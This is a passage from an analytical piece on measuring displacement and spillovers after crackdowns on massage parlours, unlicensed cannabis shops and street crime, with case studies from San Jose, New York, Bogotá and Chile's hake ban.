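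Spillovers are also hard to measure from police records. If the department borrows officers from the next district, that district will record fewer offences, which looks like diffusion of benefits. If officers follow rumours about displaced parlours into the next town, they will find some parlours that were already there, which looks like displacement. Visiting both areas at the same rate, before and after the crackdown, would avoid both mistakes.

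Complaints also affect the count. Gothamist mapped the summonses that New York issued for unlicensed cannabis sales and found the most in a zip code that includes the Lower East Side. Miranda told the council that he gave priority to areas where tips named several shops close together. A district with few summonses may have few illegal shops, or residents who do not complain. Council member Gale Brewer worried about how people who speak little English would report a shop, according to the summary of the hearing in citymeetings.nyc's *Committee on Finance* (2024).

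### Massage parlours after a closure

The Network, a nonprofit that campaigns to close illicit massage parlours, estimates that there are about 16,800 in the United States, compared with the 9,000 that Shomali and colleagues cite. Some of the gap may reflect growth in the trade, and some surely reflects differences in method. The Network has an interest in showing a large problem, but it also has a reason to be careful, because officials rely on its database when they write to landlords. The choice of figure affects how successful a campaign appears, since closing 500 parlours nationally would remove 5.6 percent of the trade on the lower count and 3 percent on the higher one.

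Local follow-up figures come mostly from police and campaigners, and none of the figures below has a comparison group of similar parlours or towns where no enforcement took place.

San Jose police had recorded 172 closures by about 2019, 92 after work with landlords and 80 after undercover operations that confirmed prostitution. Messier counted 80 massage businesses still open in the city, lawful and unlawful, against an estimate of close to 300 in 2016. Subtracting 172 from 300 leaves 128, which is 48 more than Messier counted, so either about 48 other businesses shut without police help or the 2016 estimate was too high. Any new parlours that opened in the meantime would widen the gap.

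The number of parlours closed through landlords and through undercover work doesn't show which method is better, because police may have sent officers undercover to the parlours whose landlords would not cooperate, and those may be the hardest to close for good. The total of 172 closures also doesn't show how many businesses moved, though Messier said that many reopened at new addresses under the same name, passed to a relative or left for cities with looser rules. Some became hair or nail salons, and one became a photocopying shop.

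He measured success by complaints from buyers on Rubmaps that they could no longer find sex in San Jose's parlours. The complaints are quite good evidence about San Jose, since buyers have no reason to flatter the police, but they are no evidence that there were fewer buyers in the county, because a man who gives up on San Jose can drive to the next city.

Heyrick's figures are better in one respect, because the group checked what local officials and newspapers told it against its own data. But it chose the cities it highlights because its data showed a large fall there, so these examples of success can't tell us how often ordinances succeed. One is Cedar Rapids, which had a fall of nearly 60 percent. Roswell, Georgia, which Heyrick uses as a warning, passed an early ordinance in 2004 and had 15 illicit parlours in August 2021. Heyrick works against trafficking and recommends such ordinances,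 which may affect how it interprets the successes, though it was candid about the failures.

Heyrick estimated that at least 93 percent of the illicit parlours in Aurora, Colorado, and probably all of them, closed in the three years after a May 2018 ordinance. It also reported that some had moved to Denver and its other suburbs. Aurora's officials responded by helping their neighbours write their own rules. Several suburbs passed ordinances the next year, and Denver did so in July 2021.

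That was sensible policy, but it makes the Aurora figure harder to interpret. A parlour that moved to a suburb in 2018 and closed there in 2019 would be missing from both places by 2021, so a count that year would suggest regional success. The count would be the same if the parlour had instead moved again, beyond the last suburb with an ordinance. Telling the two apart would have required counting parlours across the whole region every few months, starting before May 2018.

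The Network's founder, Ian Hassell, asks attorneys general and district attorneys to write to the owners of buildings where the group believes tenants are selling sex. He reports that about 55 percent of the parlours are evicted in places where officials send these letters, and that 89 percent of evicted parlours never reopen. If both figures are right, about 49 percent of the parlours named in letters are evicted and never reopen.

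Some of those parlours would have closed anyway. If a fifth of them would have closed over the same period with no letter, the effect is about 29 percentage points. That share can't be estimated from the parlours whose landlords ignored the letter, because a landlord is probably more willing to evict a tenant who is already behind with the rent. "Never reopen" also means only "not so far", and The Network may not recognise an old parlour under a new name in another town. Hassell is promoting the method he is measuring, so an independent count would be useful.

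### New York's padlocks

New York City's campaign against unlicensed cannabis shops, Operation Padlock to Protect, produced far more numbers than any massage crackdown, but they are hard to use. One problem is that estimates of how many shops there were to close varied widely. Officials had estimated about 2,900. Council Member Brewer, who had pressed for the closures, told the sheriff she had heard 1,400, 2,800, 3,000 and 3,600, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Council Member Brewer questions Sheriff Miranda on illegal cannabis shop closures* (2024). The city had closed about 1,100 shops by then, which was nearly four-fifths of the lowest figure and less than a third of the highest.

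Huffman reported an estimate of 2,600 illicit shops still open that September. The estimate probably came from subtraction rather than a new count, since a council committee had put the original total at 3,600, CRB Monitor reported, and the city had closed just over 1,000. The subtraction assumes that no shop had opened, reopened or given up on its own since May. Miranda pointed out that some had given up, and citymeetings.nyc's *Update on the status of unlicensed cannabis shop closures and compliance* (2024) lists 140 locations that changed their business and more than 950 that passed inspection. Passing does not prove that a shop had reformed, because in many cases deputies had to issue a warning and come back later, which gave the owner time to clear the shelves.

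Officials gave different counts of closures at different times. In a mid-September 2024 letter, the sheriff's office reported 983. At the hearing, Miranda said that deputies had sealed 1,152 locations and that about 875 still had their seals, according to the transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *Explanation of withdrawn ceiling orders and current sealing statistics* (2024). Speaking to reporters afterward, Miranda gave 1,078, as West Side Spirit's *Sheriff Miranda* (2024) reported, and the mayor's spokesperson gave 1,108.

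The last pair of figures is the most informative, because the difference of 277 can be explained. Gothamist found that the sheriff had lifted 139 seals after administrative hearings and had returned the other 138 storefronts to landlords whose tenants had left. So four months into the crackdown, about 12 percent of the sealed shops were free to reopen and another 12 percent were back with their landlords, and nobody was tracking what happened to those storefronts next. Some of the shops that were free to reopen may not have done so. ABC News' *NYC's latest crackdown on illegal weed shops is finally shutting them down* reported that some shops closed even though they had beaten their fines.

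Evidence of unlawful reopening is mostly anecdotal. ABC7 New York reported that city officials padlocked a shop at 87th Street and Columbus Avenue on a Wednesday in May 2024, and that Brewer found it open the next morning. Police closed it again. The neighbourhood news site West Side Rag hesitated to report closures because it feared readers would see the shops open two days later. Ingrid Simonovic, who leads the deputy sheriffs' union, told the council that many shops were reopening. She had first-hand sources, but she was in dispute with the sheriff over her members' workload.

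Some sellers kept selling after their shops closed. On Nostrand Avenue in Brooklyn, Gothamist's reporter found vendors selling from lawn chairs outside a darkened storefront, and a former customer of one closed shop said he now bought on the street from people he had grown up with. Council members also complained of sales from trucks. Miranda agreed with Brewer that few new shops were opening, yet in the same hearing he mentioned 161 newly reported locations, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Challenges with new and relocated illegal cannabis shops* (2024). He thought some of these might belong to sellers whose shops had been sealed and who had rented elsewhere and changed their names. Matching phone numbers or lease guarantors could have tested that, but his office kept its enforcement data mainly in spreadsheets.

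Other customers went to lawful sellers. The manager of The Cannabis Place, a licensed dispensary in Queens, told ABC News that business had risen by about 35 percent since the crackdown began. Citywide sales are weaker evidence of this shift, because the number of licensed dispensaries grew from about 60 to 160 between mid-2024 and April 2025, which would have raised legal sales even without the closures.

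Closures slowed sharply after the first summer. The city had closed 1,300 shops by March 2025, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Sheriff's office enforcement of unlicensed cannabis sales* (2025), and nearly 1,400 by May. Engquist's count in July 2026 was still only "more than 1,400". The inspection figures suggest that, at least for the first winter, closures fell because deputies made fewer visits, not because the city had run out of illegal shops. Deputies made 5,059 inspections in a little over four months up to September 2024 and only about 640 in the next six months. They closed roughly one shop for every four or five inspections in the first period, and the rate was at least as high in the second.

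The law limited each padlocking to one year, so the city had to start removing padlocks in May 2025. That was the natural time to begin counting reopenings. Instead, the NYC Mayor's Office announced help for landlords in finding lawful tenants, in a press release that quotes the mayor as saying the city had padlocked "thousands" of shops.

The council had by then required quarterly enforcement reports. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 131* (2024) lists their required contents, which include inspections, summonses, sealing orders and the addresses where inspectors found illicit products, but not reopenings. An evaluator could find some reopenings by looking for addresses that appear in more than one report. But the first reporting period began in September 2024, after the busiest months, and the requirement expired in January 2026, a day after the last report fell due.

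Miranda had refused to publish the city's own list of closed shops, arguing that it could harm businesses that proved innocent. The concern was reasonable, since dozens of owners were by then suing over the closures. But the state's cannabis office gave Huffman the dates, names and addresses of 345 shops it had shut, which is enough for anyone to revisit the sites.

A shop's name may not be enough to match records of closures. *New York City ordered to lift padlock on smoke shop* (Cannabis Business Times) reported that a judge ordered the city in October 2024 to unseal Cloud Corner, a smoke shop in Queens. The Queens District Attorney (2026) listed a Cloud Corner on Francis Lewis Boulevard in Queens among five shops padlocked between November 2025 and January 2026. It may be the same shop, a second branch or an unrelated business with the same name, and only comparing addresses and owners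 would settle it.

Los Angeles County offers the closest thing to a before-and-after count of sellers. *Licensed and unlicensed cannabis outlets in Los Angeles County* reports that the number of unlicensed outlets advertising online fell from 268 in 2019 to 137 in 2020. Nearly half of the 2020 outlets were not in the 2019 database, so only about 70 of the original 268 were still advertising from the same listings. Some of the new outlets may have been the old operators at new addresses. The count has no comparison area, and it would miss any seller who kept trading but stopped advertising.

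Counts of closures are much more common than causal evidence on where the trade goes afterward. Chang and Jacobson (2017) tested how cannabis dispensary closures in Los Angeles affected crime on the surrounding streets, but their test leaves open whether the sellers moved.

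## Choosing a comparison when activity can move

Counts taken before and after a crackdown, like those from San Jose and Aurora, mix the effect of enforcement with everything else that affected the trade in the meantime. The usual remedy is to compare the targeted places with similar places that police left alone, which works only if the crackdown did not change the comparison places too. Displaced businesses are most likely to reopen in neighbouring districts, so a crackdown may change those districts even though their shared customers, rents and police force make them seem the natural comparison.

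### An invented city

In a hypothetical city with 200 illicit businesses, police crack down in some districts and change nothing in the others. A year later, an evaluator counts the businesses again without missing any.

| Districts | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 50 | 30 | −20 |
| Adjacent | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Distant | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Whole city | 200 | 190 | −10 |

Suppose also that none of the counts would have changed without the crackdown. Its direct effect is then a fall of 20 businesses, because ten owners moved next door and ten gave up. Its spillover effect is a rise of 10, and its net effect is a fall of 10.

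An evaluator who uses the adjacent districts as the comparison subtracts their change from the change in the targeted districts and gets −20 − 10 = −30, three times the net effect. The ten owners who moved count twice, once as businesses the targeted districts lost and again as growth those districts seem to have avoided. Comparing the targeted districts with the distant ones gives the right direct effect, −20, and comparing the adjacent districts with the distant ones gives the spillover, +10.

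Statisticians call the cause of the error interference: one unit's outcome depends on whether other units were treated, meaning targeted. When the two groups start at the same size, the comparison measures

$$\text{estimate} = \text{direct effect} - \text{spillover on the comparison group}.$$

Diffusion of benefits makes the spillover negative, so the comparison understates the crackdown's effect instead of overstating it. If the crackdown had frightened ten adjacent businesses into closing, the net effect would have been a fall of 30, but the same comparison would have shown a fall of 10. An evaluator who relied on it would prefer a crackdown that pushed ten businesses next door to one that closed ten more there.

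### The weighted displacement quotient

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, devised a single number for comparing displacement with the direct effect. Their weighted displacement quotient needs a response area $R$, where police acted, a displacement area $D$ around it, and a control area $C$. The subscripts $b$ and $a$ mean before and after. The formula, as set out in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*, is

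$$\text{WDQ} = \frac{D_a/C_a - D_b/C_b}{R_a/C_a - R_b/C_b}.$$

Dividing by the control area allows for citywide trends. For the invented city, with the distant districts as the control, it gives

$$\frac{60/100 - 50/100}{30/100 - 50/100} = \frac{0.1}{-0.2} = -0.5 ,$$

so displacement undid half of the direct effect. Below −1, displacement wipes out the direct effect, and above zero there is diffusion of benefits. A companion formula, the total net effect, counts the businesses or crimes prevented overall:

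$$\left[R_b\frac{C_a}{C_b} - R_a\right] + \left[D_b\frac{C_a}{C_b} - D_a\right] = 20 - 10 = 10 .$$

Both formulas assume that the crackdown does not affect the control area. Suppose the ten owners had moved to the distant districts instead. The adjacent count would have stayed at 50, the distant count would have risen to 110, and the city would still have ended with 190 businesses. But the quotient would be +0.2, which indicates diffusion of benefits, and the total net effect would be 30. An evaluator would report that the crackdown had helped the adjacent area when it had only sent businesses farther away.

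The quotient is also unreliable when the direct effect is small. If the targeted districts had gone from 50 to 49 and the adjacent ones from 50 to 52, it would be −2, which looks alarming but is based on only three businesses. Wheeler and Ratcliffe (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, therefore prefer to add and subtract the changes themselves. They also ask for a second control area, matched to the displacement area. Splitting the invented city's distant districts into two groups of 50 gives a net effect of −20 − 0 + 10 − 0 = −10.

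Their measure has the advantage of a margin of error. Crime counts vary by chance, and if they follow the Poisson distribution, a standard model for such counts, the variance of the net change is the sum of all eight counts. That sum is 390 here, so the standard error, its square root, is about 20. The 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 49 to a rise of 29, so a net fall of 10 could easily be due to chance.

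That is probably too pessimistic for storefronts. Most parlours open this year were also open last year, whereas each year's robberies are new events, so parlour counts should vary less from year to year. Wheeler and Ratcliffe note that the test is too cautious when the counts before and after are positively correlated. But small counts are still a problem. With about five crimes in each area, the standard error is 6.3, and a fall would have to exceed 12 to be convincing, which is more than the targeted and displacement areas had combined.

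### Four designs

In the invented city, the reader knows what would have happened without the crackdown, but evaluators of real crackdowns have to estimate it. Each design they commonly use depends on an assumption that displacement can violate.

An agency that suspects more parlours than it can inspect could choose which to inspect by lottery. Random assignment makes the chosen and unchosen groups alike on average, even in unrecorded ways such as how determined the owners are, but it doesn't stop one group from affecting the other. The comparison assumes that an unchosen parlour carries on as it would have if police had targeted nobody, which is false if it picks up a closed rival's customers. Researchers can detect this effect when unchosen parlours near the chosen ones turn out differently from those farther away.

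A lottery among storefront businesses can also miss displacement. If an owner closes one parlour and opens another, evaluators who follow only the businesses in the original draw will record the closure but not the new parlour. They can avoid this by holding the lottery among blocks or towns instead and counting all the illicit businesses in each.

An agency can measure spillover by varying the intensity of enforcement across areas. It first randomly sets the share of suspected parlours that inspectors will visit in each town at none, a third or two-thirds, then randomly chooses which parlours they visit. Any difference between the unvisited parlours in heavily inspected towns and the parlours in towns with no inspections is spillover. Comparing whole-town counts gives the net effect. The design assumes that displacement stops at the town line. If it does not, uninspected towns beside heavily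 inspected ones will gain more illicit businesses than uninspected towns far away. The design needs many towns, because each one provides only a single observation of the net effect.

Most crackdowns are not random, since police go where the problem seems worst. Evaluators can still use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an untargeted area from the change in the targeted one, as in the invented city. Sorting the untargeted areas into rings by distance also helps them estimate how far spillovers reach. They can do this years after a crackdown if someone kept dated addresses. The method assumes that the outermost ring would have followed the same trend as the targeted area, and that the crackdown did not affect that ring. Evaluators can partly check the first assumption by comparing trends before the crackdown. When displacement breaks the second, the estimate keeps changing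 as they move the outer ring outward. If the estimated fall is 30 against the nearest ring, 25 against the next, and settles at 20 beyond five kilometres, spillovers probably reached about five kilometres. But distant places also tend to resemble the target less, so a very wide ring reduces the error from spillovers while making a shared trend less likely.

Synthetic control suits a crackdown in a single place. In High Point, North Carolina, police broke up a street drug market by building cases against the dealers, prosecuting the violent ones and offering the others a choice between quitting and prosecution. No other neighbourhood was quite like the target, so one evaluation compared it with a weighted average of untargeted places, with weights chosen to match the target's crime history before the crackdown. The method's main attraction is that anyone can see how close the match is.

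The places that best match a target are often nearby, where displaced dealers would go. Suppose a target with 50 businesses is compared with the average of two districts, one with 60 and the other with 40. The target falls to 30, but ten of its businesses move to the first district, which rises to 70. The average rises to 55, so the crackdown appears to have removed 25 businesses from the target when it removed 20. A jump in one of the matching districts just after the crackdown would suggest this error, as would an estimate that shrinks when the evaluator leaves out the target's neighbours. In a case like High Point, neighbourhoods in other cities are safer comparisons, but they may have different drug markets and different police.

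### Bogotá

In 2016 Bogotá, Colombia, let researchers choose by lottery which dangerous streets would get extra attention. Police and city officials had picked 1,919 street segments, each running from one junction to the next, which together accounted for 21 percent of reported crime. Of these, 756 got extra police patrols for eight months, which raised patrol time from about 92 minutes a day to 169 (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019, *Place-based interventions at scale*). The city also assigned 201 segments to receive street-light repairs and rubbish clearance, and 75 were in both groups.

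The patrols went as planned, but contractors delivered the services less consistently. They fixed the lights on 41 of the 47 segments that needed it but cleaned only 74 of the 123 that needed cleaning. The city hired no extra police, but each patrol area had about 130 segments, so doubling patrol time on two of them took only about a minute a day from each of the others. Arrests did not rise, so any effect of the patrols came from deterring or displacing offenders rather than from jailing more of them.

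Because nobody knew how far crime might move, the researchers sorted the untreated segments before the results came in, grouping them by whether the nearest treated segment was under 250 metres, 250 to 500 metres, or more than 500 metres away. They also randomized first among patrol areas and then among segments within them, to keep some untreated segments well away from treated ones. Even so, 705 of the 1,163 segments that did not get extra patrols were within 250 metres of one that did. A simple comparison of treated and untreated segments would have used those 705 as controls.

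Leaving them out biases the comparison. A segment in the crowded centre would be close to a treated one in almost any lottery, while a segment on the edge of the city seldom would. The centre also has more crime, so nearby segments would have more crime than distant ones even if patrols had no effect. The researchers corrected for this by weighting each segment by the inverse of its chance of ending up in its group. For example, a segment that ended up far from any treated street, and had a one in ten chance of doing so, counts ten times.

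Segments near treated streets also tend to be clustered. When one segment in the centre is close to a treated street, so are its neighbours, and an unrelated burst of crime there affects them all. Standard tests treat each segment as separate evidence. Blattman and colleagues call this problem "fuzzy clustering" because the clusters have no fixed boundaries that a standard correction could use. They estimate that thousands of segments amounted to only dozens of independent clusters.

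They used randomization inference. The procedure starts by assuming that every street would have had the same amount of crime whichever streets the lottery had chosen for patrols and services. A computer then reruns the lottery under the original rules, sorts the streets by distance from the newly chosen ones and calculates the "effect". After thousands of reruns, the p-value is the share in which chance alone produced an effect at least as large as the real one. Each rerun has the same clumps as the real lottery, so the method allows for them without anyone having to draw their boundaries.

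When the researchers left out the weights and used standard tests, displacement looked much larger and highly significant. With the corrections, the p-value for displacement from the patrols was 0.11, so an effect at least that large would occur by chance in about one lottery in nine. Ignoring interference can therefore lead an evaluator to exaggerate displacement as well as to miss it.

Crime fell only modestly on the treated streets. Control streets averaged 0.74 reported crimes over the eight months. Patrols cut that by an estimated 13 percent and city services by 18 percent, but neither reduction was statistically significant. Across all the treated streets, the programme prevented about 101 crimes.

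Nearby streets gained far fewer crimes each, but there were far more of them. If $N_T$ treated streets each change by $\tau$ and $N_S$ nearby streets each change by $\sigma$, the net effect is

$$N_T\,\tau + N_S\,\sigma .$$

The patrols added an estimated 0.017 crimes per nearby street, or one for every 59 streets. Over 52,095 streets, that is 872 crimes. City services added another 42. The best estimate is that the programme raised reported crime by 813, or about 2 percent.

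| Reported crimes, citywide | Estimated change | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +813 | −583 to +1,720 |
| Property | +990 | −167 to +1,769 |
| Violent | −177 | −786 to +250 |
| Homicide and sexual assault | −60 | −159 to +43 |

Every interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no displacement, but they are hard to reconcile with a large success. Blattman and colleagues concluded that they could rule out a citywide fall in crime of more than 2 to 3 percent. The published version, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021), puts the limit at 2 percent. Both limits assume that spillovers stopped at 250 metres. The researchers expected some crime to have moved farther, which would make the programme look better than it was.

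The split between property and violent crime has attracted the most interest. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief who meets a patrol goes elsewhere because he still wants the money, whereas a fight that a patrol prevents may never happen. Most mayors would accept a good deal more theft in exchange for a 5 percent fall in homicide and sexual assault. But the estimated fall shrank from 7 percent in September 2018 to 5 percent in 2019, and the abstract of the published article does not mention it. The overall message also softened after 2017, when *Pushing Crime Around the Corner?* (Blattman, Green and colleagues) stated flatly that spillovers outweighed the direct effects.

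*Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference* (2024) contradicts this split. It applied a different test to the same public data and found significant displacement of violent crime but none of property crime. The pattern suggested that offenders involved in homicides and sexual assaults tended to move farther away than the next neighbourhood. If so, part of the apparent fall in these crimes was a move beyond the 250-metre band. Displacement also disappeared in one of Blattman and colleagues' own checks, which used the number of treated streets near each street instead of whether there were any. The limit on the programme's total benefit seems better supported than any claim about which crimes moved.

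The 75 streets that got both patrols and services did best, with 57 percent fewer reported crimes, or 45.6 percent fewer in the published version, according to a summary in CEBCP's *Micro Places*. But these streets had more crime to begin with, and the result depends on how the analysis adjusts for that. Blattman and colleagues roughly estimate that extending both measures to every treated street would still have raised crime citywide because of displacement.

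### Jersey City, Medellín and Fortaleza

*Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2004) was designed to study displacement in Jersey City, New Jersey. Police cracked down on two small areas, one known for street prostitution and the other for drugs and violence. The researchers marked out an inner and an outer zone around each area, where police did nothing extra, and sent trained observers to randomly chosen streets to record what they saw.

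Prostitution and drug dealing fell in the targeted areas and in both surrounding zones, which points to diffusion of benefits. Crime was also falling citywide, though less steeply than in the targeted areas. But around the prostitution site, the observers found fewer discarded condoms in the inner zone and more in the outer one. A field researcher who spent time with the women there also found more examples of movement than the observers had.

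Offenders said they stayed because they knew the streets, their customers knew where to find them, and other areas were already taken. "You really can't deal in areas you aren't living in," one drug suspect said. Only three of about 31 arrested prostitutes and six of about 51 people arrested at the drug site said they had moved. But police had arrested all of them in the targeted areas, so the interviews would have missed anyone who had left for good. Many of those who stayed changed their hours or methods, which observers on the street could easily mistake for quitting.

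A 2015 trial in Medellín, Colombia's second city, also assigned police patrols at random. *Finite-Sample Valid Randomization Tests for Monotone Spillover Effects* (2025) describes a map of 37,055 street segments, from which police and researchers picked 967 hot spots. According to *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Randomization Tests of Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2019), 384 of these were randomly assigned extra daily patrols for six months. Blattman and colleagues summarize the results in terms close to their own findings in Bogotá, with small direct effects, no general evidence of diffusion, and an interval wide enough to include displacement. Car theft was the exception, falling both on the patrolled streets and nearby. Blattman and colleagues suspect that patrols had little influence over the organised gangs that control much of the city.

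Carvalho and Guerra studied a different kind of policing, roadblocks in Fortaleza, and found a 35 percent fall in violent crime. At each roadblock, highway police closed part of a street for five or six hours and searched about 96 vehicles. Commanders chose the sites to be unpredictable and to improve road safety, not in response to crime. The researchers divided the city into 2,562 cells and each day into four six-hour periods, then compared each cell with itself at the same time of day and on the same weekday. To test for displacement, they added up the roadblock hours in surrounding cells, giving closer cells more weight. Each extra hour of roadblock nearby was associated with 0.3 percent less violent crime, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

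The 35 percent figure applies only while police were there. Violent crime in the cell rose by 6.6 percent in the six hours after they left, then fell by about 6 percent two days later and 4.5 percent on the third day. Carvalho and Guerra conclude that these changes roughly cancel out. Over two years the roadblocks prevented about 66 violent crimes in a city that recorded some 69,000.

The roadblocks prevented so few crimes that it is very hard to show that none of them moved. If all the violence prevented by a roadblock had moved to the 17 or so cells within a kilometre, each cell would have gained about 0.0006 crimes per period, or 2 percent if those cells were as violent as the roadblock's own. A rough calculation from the published margins of error cannot rule out a rise of almost 3 percent. The Fortaleza study is therefore good evidence that roadblocks deter crime on the spot, but weaker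 evidence that no crime moved nearby.

### Why the results differ

The type of crime is part of the explanation. A person who steals or deals for a living has a lasting reason to move elsewhere, as drug traffickers in Mexico did when enforcement rose on their usual routes. Drunk drivers in India took other roads to avoid checkpoints, in an experiment that Blattman and colleagues cite. People who brawl outside a bar have no such lasting reason to move. The theory is sensible, but the re-analysis of the Bogotá data shows how easily the evidence for it can reverse.

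Most studies look for displacement only within one or two blocks of the target, or about 100 to 150 metres, so they can miss crime that moves farther. The Bogotá study looked up to 500 metres away, and Carvalho and Guerra looked up to 1.5 kilometres. *Outcome Modeling in Design-Based Inference for Spatial Settings* (2026), a re-analysis of a randomised hot spots experiment, concluded that large displacement within a kilometre was unlikely but that small displacement was possible. Looking farther can also make displacement harder to detect, because the displaced crime is spread over more streets and the rise on each is smaller.

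Tobón, one of the Bogotá researchers, gave a hypothetical example in Méndez Beck's *Place-based interventions with Santiago Tobón*. In it, a city has 100 hot spots with ten crimes each. Police treat half of them, and crime there drops to zero. The ten crimes from each treated hot spot move to its 20 neighbouring streets, spread evenly, so all 500 crimes still happen. The fall of ten crimes per hot spot is easy to detect, but the rise of half a crime per neighbouring street is not, so a researcher might well report a great success with no significant displacement.

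The typical hot spots study is much smaller, with fewer than 30 treated places. When such a study reports no significant displacement, it is often only because the study was too small to detect any. A review of 102 interventions, which Blattman and colleagues cite, found signs of diffusion in a quarter of them and signs of displacement in another quarter. Among the nine larger and better hot spots studies, six pointed to diffusion and three to displacement. This evidence favours diffusion, but not by enough to assume it in advance.

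Duration may explain some of the difference between Fortaleza and Bogotá. Offenders have little reason to learn new streets during a five-hour roadblock, but more reason during eight months of patrols. Displacement may also fade once police leave. An evaluator who counts crimes only during a crackdown cannot tell a permanent move from a temporary one. For this reason, Sorg, Haberman and colleagues returned in *Foot Patrol in Violent Crime Hot Spots* to a Philadelphia experiment whose first evaluation had found displacement.

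### From streets to storefronts

Running an illicit massage parlour or gambling room is more like the property crimes in Bogotá than the brawls, because the owner has a lasting financial motive. The reasons that kept offenders in place in Jersey City apply to storefronts too, though perhaps less strongly. Regular customers tie an owner to a neighbourhood, but they can follow a phone number to a new address. A parlour owner who moves mostly risks a bad lease, rather than the violence a street dealer could face from whoever already works in the new area.

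Storefronts also take longer to move than street dealers, so an eight-month study could end before a new parlour opens. Counts six months, a year and two years after a closure would catch more of the moves. The activity can move farther too. The two Passaic spas sent callers to another city, and some of Aurora's parlours moved to Denver and its suburbs, far outside any of the bands used in the street studies.

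Closing a business is also a different treatment from patrolling a street. The Bogotá patrols did not remove people or property, while a closure can keep a shop out of use for a year. One would therefore expect closures to have larger direct effects than patrols, and also to cause more displacement, because the owner cannot just wait for the officers to leave.

The closest match among place-based studies is *Macro-brothels as crime attractors* (Soto and Summers, 2020), which used the weighted displacement quotient to measure crime after two large brothels closed in Castelldefels, near Barcelona. Crime fell modestly around the brothels and also fell in the rest of the town, which suggests diffusion of benefits. But the town had passed an ordinance to stop the brothels from relocating there, so the study cannot separate the effect of the closures from that of the ordinance. It also measured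 local crime and not commercial sex, so its results would look the same if the brothels' customers and workers had moved to the next town.

For storefronts, the unit of comparison should be as large as the market, probably a whole town. Towns that already plan to tighten enforcement could draw lots for which go first. They could count illicit businesses and advertisements for private flats in every town before the first crackdown and at intervals afterwards. The towns still waiting would serve as the comparison, and those farthest from the early starters would be least likely to receive displaced activity. If the agencies also inspected some businesses at random, their counts would depend less on where officers chose to look.

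Randomization inference shows how many towns such a study needs. If a county picks three of its six towns by lottery, only 20 draws are possible. Even the strongest result, with all three doing better than every other town, would happen by luck one time in 20. Picking six of twelve towns allows 924 draws, so a clear difference would be much more convincing. Few counties have twelve towns with enough illicit businesses to count, so several counties would have to share one lottery.

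## How businesses learn to avoid inspection

Counting storefronts before and after a crackdown shows which ones closed and where new ones opened, but it misses businesses that stay at the same address and change their hours or how they sell, as many of the Jersey City offenders did. Such changes are hard to measure because an evaluator has to see what the business hides from inspectors. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) measured them through an experiment on vendors of illegal fish in Chile.

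### A fish ban

Chile bans the catching and sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. Overfishing threatens hake, which poorer Chileans eat more than any other fish. The fishermen work at night from hundreds of scattered villages, so the national fisheries service chose to inspect the vendors who sell hake in outdoor markets. Vendors travel in groups on rounds of markets called circuits. A group might sell in one market on Sundays and Wednesdays and in another on Tuesdays and Fridays.

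In September 2015 the researchers used a lottery to assign inspections to 83 of the 106 circuits in the country's five central regions, excluding Santiago. Officials searched every fish stall in these circuits, confiscated any hake and fined the seller $200, about two weeks' earnings. The lottery also determined when they inspected. They were to keep a regular schedule in 39 circuits, such as the same mornings every week, and vary the days in the other 44. They were to inspect 34 circuits twice a week and 49 once a week. The inspectors did not know they were part of an experiment.

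The researchers tested a consumer campaign at the same time. The fisheries service mailed letters to about 20,000 addresses, handed out 80,000 flyers and hung 3,000 posters, all asking people to respect the ban. The lottery assigned 42 circuits to both inspections and the campaign, 41 to inspections only, 14 to the campaign only and nine to neither.

To see what vendors did when no inspector was there, the researchers trained 29 mystery shoppers, mostly women between 40 and 50, who looked like the usual customers. The shoppers asked for hake even when none was on display. They made 908 visits that September without knowing which markets the inspectors were visiting, and the researchers never told the fisheries service which stalls had sold the shoppers hake.

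The shoppers found that vendors avoided fines in two ways. Some kept hake out of sight and sold it on request. Others sold it on ice and said they had frozen it in August, before the ban. The ban covered frozen hake too, but inspectors were more lenient about it. Many vendors told the shoppers that the "frozen" fish was fresh. The researchers had not expected this trick and began recording it only after the shoppers reported it.

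### What the shoppers found

The share of vendors openly selling hake fell 17.8 percentage points more in inspected circuits than in control circuits. When the researchers also counted hidden and frozen hake, the difference shrank to 13.0 points. With a standard error of 8.9, this smaller difference could be due to chance. The campaign's effect was about 13 points on either measure, because no vendor in the campaign-only circuits hid or froze fish. Adding the campaign to inspections made almost no difference.

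The design of the inspections mattered more. The table shows the extra fall in the share of stalls selling hake in any form.

| Measure | Extra fall (points) | Standard error | Cost per fish saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign only | 13.1 | 7.4 | $4.98 |
| Inspections, regular schedule | 6.0 | 8.3 | $13.11 |
| Inspections, changing days | 19.2 | 9.4 | $4.51 |
| Inspections, twice a week | 7.0 | 9.5 | $17.79 |
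| Inspections, once a week | 16.2 | 9.0 | $4.13 |

The difference between regular and changing inspection schedules is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.036). Changing the days cost about 10 percent more, because inspectors had to be available for longer, but it saved roughly three times as many fish. The evidence for a difference between inspecting once and twice a week is much weaker (p = 0.28), and that comparison alone does not justify cutting inspections.

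About three in ten of the circuits due for inspection had no recorded visit all month, and about two in ten of the control circuits had at least one. These departures from the plan made the groups more alike, so actual visits probably had larger effects than the table shows.

In the first week of the ban, vendors rarely hid or froze their hake. By the end of the month, nearly 70 percent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits were hiding or freezing it, and after a fourth visit virtually all of them were. The two inspection frequencies had similar effects early in the month, but by the end, vendors who were inspected more often were selling more hake.

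Some vendors also shifted their sales to different days. In the second half of the month, the same vendor was more likely to sell hake on weekdays when inspectors had not come than on weekdays when they had. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak treat this evidence as suggestive because inspectors chose which market in a circuit to visit, partly for convenience. They also designed their tests of learning after registering the experiment, which gave them more freedom to find patterns that fitted.

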